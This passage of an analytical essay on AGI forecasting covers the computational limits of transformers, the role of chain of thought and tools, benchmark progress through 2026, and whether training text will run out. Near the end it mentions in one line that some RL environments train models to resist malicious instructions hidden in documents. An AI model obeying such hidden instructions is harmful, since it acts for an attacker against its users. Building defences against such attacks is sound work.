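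Any intractability proof also has to be consistent with the existence of humans. Guerzhoy argues that if human language comes from a physical process on Earth, and producing creatures capable of it is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P differs from NP. It is simpler to doubt that the task was intractable. Evolution shows that a search without foresight produced a mind once, using computation that Cotra estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This does not directly refute the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

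Even a valid proof would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because intractability describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not how large it is for a given size. A method that needs 2 to the power n/100 steps is intractable in the technical sense, yet it takes only about a thousand steps when n = 1,000. A method that needs n¹⁰ steps is polynomial but takes 10³⁰ steps for the same n. The theorem contains no figure that could be converted into years, so it does not support the comparison with the lifetime of the sun.

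If the situations people deal with required close to 2ⁿ operations, where n is a situation's length in bits, doubling the available computing power every year would let developers handle situations only one bit longer each year. That would count against AGI in 2050 almost as heavily as against AGI in 2027. To distinguish between the two forecasts, a critic would need to estimate how many FLOP are required for situations of the relevant length and when a developer could have that much computing power.

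## What transformers can and cannot compute

The Ingenia Theorem concerns whether a learner can find a suitable program. Other results concern what a language model can compute after training. They show that the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can solve only a narrow class of problems if it has to answer immediately. Like Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons, these results hold for any weights.

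Sikka and Sikka (2025) went further in *Hallucination Stations*, arguing that language models cannot carry out or check tasks above a certain complexity, and that the same is true of agents, systems that use a language model to act on their own over many steps. Their paper does not define AGI, but if they were right, agents built on transformers could hardly meet any of the usual definitions. Their result is sound for immediate answers, but their argument about agents fails because a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers and can also run other programs.

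### How a transformer writes one token

A transformer writes text one token at a time. In outline, following the description in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), it works like this:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers that also records the token's position.
2. In each layer, every position collects information from the positions before it. It gives each of them a weight according to its relevance and adds up their vectors in those proportions. Engineers call this attention. A small network then processes each position separately.
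3. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one.
4. The program adds that token to the text and starts again.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses all of them for every token. A longer text gives each layer more work but adds no layers. In one run through the layers, called a pass, a calculation can build on another result only if that result comes from a lower layer, so the number of consecutive steps has a fixed maximum.

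The length of the text also determines the total computation in a pass. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, which takes on the order of N²·d operations for N tokens and vectors of d numbers. Sikka and Sikka ran a small Llama model from Meta and found that any 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 FLOP, whether it asked the model to explain renewable energy or solve a quadratic equation. Nearly all of this is the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, since attention adds little for such a short prompt. The model can use more computation on a harder question only by writing more tokens.

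### What one pass can compute

Theorists describe a single pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in its longest chain from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, much like one of Rosenblatt's units. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length.

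Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the model stores numbers with a precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can add, multiply and divide such numbers. Each transformer layer performs a fixed sequence of these operations at all positions in parallel, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit also has fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

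TC⁰ contains some nontrivial problems, such as parity, which Minsky and Papert's restricted perceptrons could not compute. It probably does not contain the problem of working out where each of five different cups in a row ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and third cups". A person can do this easily by updating the order after each instruction. A circuit can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but that takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions and twenty for about a million, so the circuit's depth grows with the length of the list.

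A circuit of fixed depth can find the answer for four cups by counting, but nobody knows of one that can do so for five. David Barrington showed in 1989 that if one existed, TC⁰ would equal the class NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the conjecture that the five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰ as widely held. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that lie outside TC⁰ under similar assumptions, including SAT, systems of linear equations, and the planning problem that Bylander studied.

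He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers. Without writing out intermediate steps, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 instructions before losing track, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Unlike most of the hardness results that critics of AI have cited, this limit does not depend on rare worst cases. If the conjecture is right, a fixed-depth circuit does no better than guessing on long *random* lists of instructions.

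Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies to inputs that are long enough, but it does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. They pointed out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which every chatbot does when it writes an answer of more than one token.

### How written steps change the result

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction and read it back, so each pass needs to apply only one instruction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. In the table, n is the length of the input in tokens.

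| Written steps | When n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most what a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cup problem |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
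| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. The rows below the logarithmic one follow from a general rule. With t written steps, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, and an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. A transformer with polynomially many written steps can therefore solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

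The rule shows that suitable weights exist for a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. Like the universal approximation theorems, it does not show that training will find them. He and colleagues did find them for small models, which they trained to write out every intermediate result. These models solved the 60-answer problem perfectly for lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

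Larger general-purpose models did worse on the same problem. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time with 4 instructions and 29% with 8. With more than 8 instructions, it never scored above 7.5%, although a chain of thought makes the problem easy in theory.

He and colleagues also took four open models that were solving competition mathematics problems, erased their chains of thought and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The researchers interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems that need no sequential work. But nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on these problems, so the drop shows only that the models rely on their written steps.

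A transformer can also add depth without writing text, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses such designs. The number of repetitions still has to grow with the size of the problem, because a fixed number gives another circuit of fixed depth.

### How many steps a problem needs

If written steps remove the limit, the remaining difficulty is how many steps a problem takes. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer in which only a limited amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part at each step. They proved that three simple problems require a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: deciding whether a string of digits contains more ones than zeros, known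 as majority; deciding whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number; and finding a route through one-way streets.

For each problem, the proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but look the same to the simplified model. The model receives identical information at every step, so it writes the same chain of thought and gives the same answer for both inputs, which is wrong for one of them. With a longer chain, the two inputs can't be made to look the same at every step.

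They then gave the three problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with inputs of up to about 100 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input. A single threshold gate solves majority, which puts the problem well within TC⁰, yet GPT-5.2 needed written steps to solve it. A trained model can therefore do far less in a single pass than the theorem allows.

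Long chains take a lot of computation because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so ten times as many tokens take up to a hundred times as much attention computation. They are also slow, because the model cannot start a token before it has finished the previous one. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours. Faster chips would shorten that, but extra copies of the model would help only if the problem splits into parts that they can work on separately.

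### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Varin Sikka of Stanford and Vishal Sikka of the software company Vianai Systems assume that a language model does N²·d work. They combine this with the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem states that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems it cannot solve with less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

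N²·d is the work for one token, but the conclusion is about a whole answer. One of their own examples shows the difference. They say that a model cannot list every string of length k made from two symbols, because there are 2ᵏ of them. For k = 10, a model that lists all 1,024 strings makes at least one pass for each. For k = 100, no computer could finish the list, so the example does not expose a weakness of language models. They also say a model cannot count these strings, but the answer is 2ᵏ, which a model can work out without listing them.

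Another of their examples fails even for a single pass. The usual way of multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications. The prompt must contain all 20,000 entries, so N is at least 20,000 and N² alone is at least 400 million. By their formula, the model performs far more operations than the task requires. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need n³ steps, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication is one of them, and Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969.

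Tomlinson and colleagues use the same theorem correctly. If every method of solving a problem takes at least t(n) steps, and one pass through the transformer takes about n², the chain of thought must contain at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster method. For a problem that needs n³ steps, the minimum is about n tokens. When n is 1,000, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce that many in 20 seconds.

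The minimum chain of thought becomes prohibitively long for problems that are intractable for every computer. If P differs from NP, no transformer can solve every case of an NP-hard problem with a chain of polynomial length. For specific problems in P, such as finding routes, theorists have proved almost no useful lower limits on running time, so researchers can infer little this way about how long the chains must be.

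Sikka and Sikka briefly consider models that write a chain of thought, and doubt that these escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step still has the same bounded complexity. But every computer processor also performs only simple operations, and it can perform billions of them in a row. Their second, better reason is that many complex tasks would require far more tokens than are available for reasoning. This is a limit on resources, which developers can loosen by allowing longer chains or finding shorter solutions.

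### Agents, checking and tools

Sikka and Sikka extend the argument to agents that check each other's work. In their travelling salesman example, one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. To check this without shortcuts, a second agent would have to compare the route with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others. No person could make that many comparisons either. But a method from 1962 can solve the problem for 20 cities in a few hundred million operations. Many other tasks resemble the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

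They also concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This undermines most of their conclusion about agents, because an agent normally calls its model repeatedly, each time with new information, and the number of operations is the same whether those calls go to one model or to several.

An agent can also hand a calculation to another program. If it writes ten lines of code to multiply two matrices, the limits on transformers don't apply to the computer that runs the code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested how much this helps by having models predict the next step of reasoning problems of increasing depth, where guessing succeeds once in 220 attempts. Without tools, every model, including frontier models, got worse as the problems became deeper. When they could run code, the frontier models stayed accurate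 at large depths, and a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters was almost perfect. A model still needs some ability of its own to write the right program, and small models without reasoning training improved with tools but still declined with depth.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment from Apple as evidence that reasoning models do not escape the limit they describe. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's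 agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and compared some of them with versions that answer without a chain of thought. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better. On harder puzzles the reasoning models did better, but on the hardest ones both kinds solved almost none. In the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing most were failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

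Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made two objections that led to changes in the experiment. First, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, but the models could write at most 64,000. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs.

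Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His result suggests that the models could produce the method but had trouble carrying it out step by step. That is still a weakness, but it matters less in a system that can run programs.

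Shojaee and colleagues point out in reply that the length limit does not explain the collapse at eight discs. The models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still began to fail at about eight discs when asked for only a few moves at a time. In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

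Small errors explain part of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would complete the 31 moves for five discs in 73% of attempts, the 255 moves for eight discs in 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten discs almost never. Its success rate would drop steeply at about eight discs even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. The theory of transformers predicts no barrier at eight discs, since each move follows from a simple rule and a chain of thought is long enough to hold all 255 moves.

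### Mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and results have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. At its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI had corrected the set between the two scores and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for an increase this large.

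ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Humans can solve all of the games. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

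The 37-point gap matters here because both runs used the same model. Theorems about a single pass describe only the model. The score depends on the whole system, including what it can store and look up between passes, so an argument about what agents can do has to cover that system.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This leaves little room for error, as long as the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain mistakes, and mathematicians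 had not had time to review most of them before publication.

None of this contradicts Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which is about a single pass, because reasoning models make thousands of passes before they answer. The results do refute the practical conclusion that language models cannot solve or check difficult problems. They also show that the collapse at eight discs did not reflect a general limit on reasoning. Sikka and Sikka's advice to take extreme care where accuracy matters is still reasonable because models make mistakes, but this has little to do with the time hierarchy theorem.

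### Reliability over long tasks

A system can complete a long task with very few mistakes if it catches errors along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Each call to the language model produced only one move. The model received only the overall strategy and the current position of the discs, and the system compared several answers before it accepted a move.

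To have an even chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, a system must make fewer than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves, and no current model is that reliable by itself. But if a model is wrong 1% of the time and the system takes a majority vote among nine answers for each move, the majority is wrong only about once in 80 million moves, provided the mistakes are independent. The system would then complete the whole puzzle in roughly 99% of attempts.

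Voting helps much less when a model makes the same mistake every time. The system also needed people to provide the strategy and divide the task into single moves, and few jobs come with such instructions. Mathematics is unusually favourable because the proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof, so a model can try many times and keep only the proofs that pass. OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed more often than not on the company's own research tasks in October 2026.

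A job that takes a person several weeks may involve thousands of decisions. If an agent makes 1,000 of them and cannot correct any, it needs an error rate below 0.07% to succeed half the time. An agent that notices most of its mistakes can succeed as often with a much higher error rate. No theorem about transformers sets a minimum for either the error rate or the share of mistakes that go unnoticed, so forecasters have to estimate both from measurements such as METR's time horizon.

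## Whether there is enough training data

Theorems about transformers describe what a network can compute with the right weights. Developers need examples to find those weights, and forecasts that extend the growth of training runs to 2030 assume that there will be enough. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human-written text would run out between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and the shortage now looks more likely to make progress more expensive than to stop it. A shortage of examples of expert work is harder to rule out, and it matters more for broad AGI than for narrower milestones such as an Automated Coder.

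### What learning theory says about the number of examples

Learning theory can say how many examples are enough if the learner chooses from a limited set of rules. Suppose one of these rules is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it still fits m random examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With H rules to choose from, the chance that at least one bad rule fits every example is at most H times that. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

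m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

examples. The earlier figure of 70,000 examples for programs of 1,000 bits comes from this formula.

The formula greatly overestimates how much data neural networks need. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. If each parameter takes 32 bits, ln H is about 37 million, and the formula requires about 260 million photographs to guarantee an error rate of 14%, which the network reached with 50,000.

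The formula is still correct, because it gives a number of examples that is enough to learn any pattern the network could represent. The claim that a network *needs* about as many examples as it has parameters relies on a different result, based on the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For some data, no method can learn reliably from far fewer examples than the VC dimension. This is also a worst-case result, and photographs are much easier to learn from than the worst case.

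Zhang and colleagues then gave every training photograph a random label. The labels now had no relation to the photographs, but the same network still fitted all 50,000 of them perfectly. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing. A bound that depends only on the network's size and the number of examples has to hold for both experiments, so it cannot guarantee better than 10% accuracy even with the real labels. The usual precautions against memorising did not explain the difference either, since removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs only from 89% to 86% with the real labels.

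*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a learner able to represent almost anything generalises well. Part of the answer must be an inductive bias towards patterns found in real data, but nobody can yet calculate from that bias how many examples a learner needs, so forecasters rely on measurements.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The most influential measurements come from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which reports on more than 400 language models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. The fitted formula, named after a model called Chinchilla, is

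L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- E is the unavoidable part of the loss, 1.69 in DeepMind's fit.
- A/Nᵅ is the loss due to having only N parameters. DeepMind estimated A as about 406 and α as 0.34.
- B/Dᵝ is the loss due to having only D tokens of training text. Here B was about 411 and β was 0.28.

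Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as much text would reduce the last term by only about half.

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to divide it between parameters (N) and training tokens (D), since C ≈ 6ND. Because the scaling exponents α and β are similar, N and D should grow at about the same rate when compute increases. DeepMind found that the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier developers had made their models too large for their data. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and clearly outperformed it.

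*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A company with millions of users also pays for every answer, so it may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 200 tokens per parameter. This practice, called overtraining, uses up the supply of text sooner.

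### Estimates of the stock of text

*Will we run out of ML data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022), compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of text. It predicted that, without major improvements in how efficiently models use data, high-quality text would run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Overall, members of the team thought there was only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

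Two findings led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of the stock of training text. In 2022 it had assumed that good text was about half web pages and half books, papers and other curated sources, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated text, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Other experiments showed that a model can train on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

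The revised estimate, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10–40% of this without harming their models, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once.

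The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold each year. The researchers combined that trend with a projection based on compute and the Chinchilla ratio. They gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, the date moved to 2027.

If training datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock of text would make it last only about ten months longer. The researchers assume that the web grows by at most about 10% a year, far too slowly to keep up.

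### The forecast in late 2026

The date forecast in 2022 passed without a halt, but others kept repeating the forecast after Epoch AI had lost confidence in it. In April 2024, the Stanford AI Index still warned that companies could run out of text within months. By then, Epoch AI's director was telling Semafor that enough remained for another five or six years (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*).

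The revised forecast has fared better so far, but outsiders can check it only in part. Llama 3 had 15 trillion training tokens in April 2024. A year later Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay. The Qwen 3 figure is 2.4 times the Llama 3 figure. At that annual growth rate, the largest datasets would reach roughly 130 trillion tokens by October 2026, less than half the effective stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their datasets, so outsiders don't know whether any of them has reached that size.

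Elon Musk claims that AI companies have already exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). The disclosed datasets do not support this claim for text in general, though it may be nearly true of books and scientific papers.

Developers may not be able to use all the data that Villalobos and colleagues counted. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, and that Reddit earns about $60 million a year from licensing its discussions. Such fees are small for a company that spends billions on chips, but for some languages there is little text to buy. According to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by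 2028.

### A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Forecasts for 2030 often consider a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, leaving aside for now whether anyone could power it. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so the developer would want

N = √(2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 120) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ parameters
D = 20N ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

The run needs 800 trillion tokens, nearly three times the effective stock of 300 trillion. That stock already counts repeated text, so the number of passes depends on how much distinct text there is. With 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, the run needs between 4 and 16 passes.

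How much those passes are worth is the subject of Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. From about 400 training runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

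D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The early repeats count almost as much as new text, but the benefit fades quickly after about 16 passes. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however often a model trains on the text, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also points out. For the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula gives the following values.

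| Distinct usable text | Passes needed | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion tokens | 4 | 740 trillion tokens |
| 100 trillion tokens | 8 | 660 trillion tokens |
| 50 trillion tokens | 16 | 520 trillion tokens |

Even the result in the last row is not disastrous. But Muennighoff and colleagues tested at most 900 billion training tokens, about 900 times fewer than this run would use. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that very large datasets already contain a lot of repeated information. For example, ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more about buildings than a few hundred would, so repeating them would help less than repeating a small dataset does. Another commenter replies that more text still gives the model more examples of rare things, which it has not yet learned properly. Neither commenter offers a measurement at this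 scale.

A developer could also keep to 300 trillion effective tokens and spend the extra computation on a larger model. With the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, that model would have about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By DeepMind's formula, the avoidable part of its loss would be 0.043, compared with 0.037 if text were unlimited. A developer with unlimited text could reach 0.043 with a little over a third of the computation. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the shortage would therefore cause a delay of about nine months. The larger model would also be nearly three times as expensive to run as the one trained on unlimited text. Epoch AI expects this strategy to provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before it stops helping.

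This assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many developers now build sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. These get more out of the same computation but need more text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model using one in 32 of its parameters might need 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio the run would need about 2,800 trillion tokens, or 14 to 56 passes over the distinct text, which is more than repetition could supply. The developer would have to give up some of the benefit of sparse models, so the shortage would probably cause a delay of more than nine months.

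### Training methods for scarce data

Developers designed current training methods when text was plentiful and computation was scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that suit the opposite situation, using only 200 million tokens of web text and setting no limit on computation.

When Kim and colleagues used standard methods, too many passes over the training text eventually made their models worse, because the models memorised it. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not account for this. They noticed that some of their runs failed this way, but left most of those runs out when fitting the formula. Kim and colleagues prevented the problem with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, discouraging memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times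 the usual one.

The researchers gained even more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers extrapolated that unlimited computation would raise this to 5.17 times. They then trained a single small model on text generated by a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the system need not take much computation to run.

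A factor of four would cover most of the shortfall in the worked example, but that gain is uncertain for two reasons. Kim and colleagues' largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens of distinct text, and their prediction that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation from four dataset sizes. Their method also used roughly 10,000 times the computation that the Chinchilla ratio would assign to 200 million tokens, with five models making about 16 passes over the text. For 100 trillion tokens, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only about 70 times the Chinchilla amount. A developer in 2030 could therefore use better weight decay and perhaps average a few models, but could not come close to 10,000 times the Chinchilla amount.

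There is a lot of human data beyond public web text, but it is hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using private messages would gravely violate privacy. Ten million people typing full-time could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Computer code is more practical. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when models are tested on ordinary language.

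### Synthetic data

Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is uncertain whether a model can learn anything from such text.

The usual objection to training models on other models' output is model collapse. Suppose a fact appears once in every million sentences of human writing, and a model that reproduces this frequency writes 500,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Over several generations, rare facts and unusual styles disappear. 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean newspaper article, describes a study in *Nature* in which models trained this way lost information about the original distribution and produced nonsense within a few generations.

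That outcome depends largely on replacing human text with generated text, which developers don't have to do. Kim and colleagues had a model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model did much better than the first. This is surprising because the first model was trained only on the original text, so the text it generated added no new information. The process seems to work like averaging two separately trained models, which gets more out of the same data.

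Checking a model's answers can add new information to the training data. For example, Lean can check mathematical proofs. If a developer keeps only the solutions that pass, the next model learns from answers that its predecessor found only occasionally. The same approach works for code, which a computer can run, and for games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Language models have improved most in mathematics and programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes programming as the easiest part of AI research to supply with data, because code is checkable and the experts already work at the companies.

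### Reinforcement-learning environments

Developers now build environments in which a model can practise longer tasks. An environment might consist of a simulated office computer, a task such as correcting a set of accounts, and a program that scores the result. The model tries the task many times, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The number of attempts depends on computing power, not on how much people have written.

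*Slowdown After 2028* raised a serious doubt about this kind of training, citing a comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when they had only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The training may therefore have taught the models nothing new and only made them more reliable at things they could already do.

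This concern was reasonable in spring 2025, but it is harder to maintain now that models have solved research problems that every earlier model failed to solve. Developers also used larger base models in that period and do not publish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Building the environments is a more lasting limit. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. For instance, training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents requires people who are very good at writing such attacks, and there are few of them. Building environments too quickly, he said, would "just produce slop". McIntyre sells environments, so he has an interest in describing them as both difficult to make and scalable.

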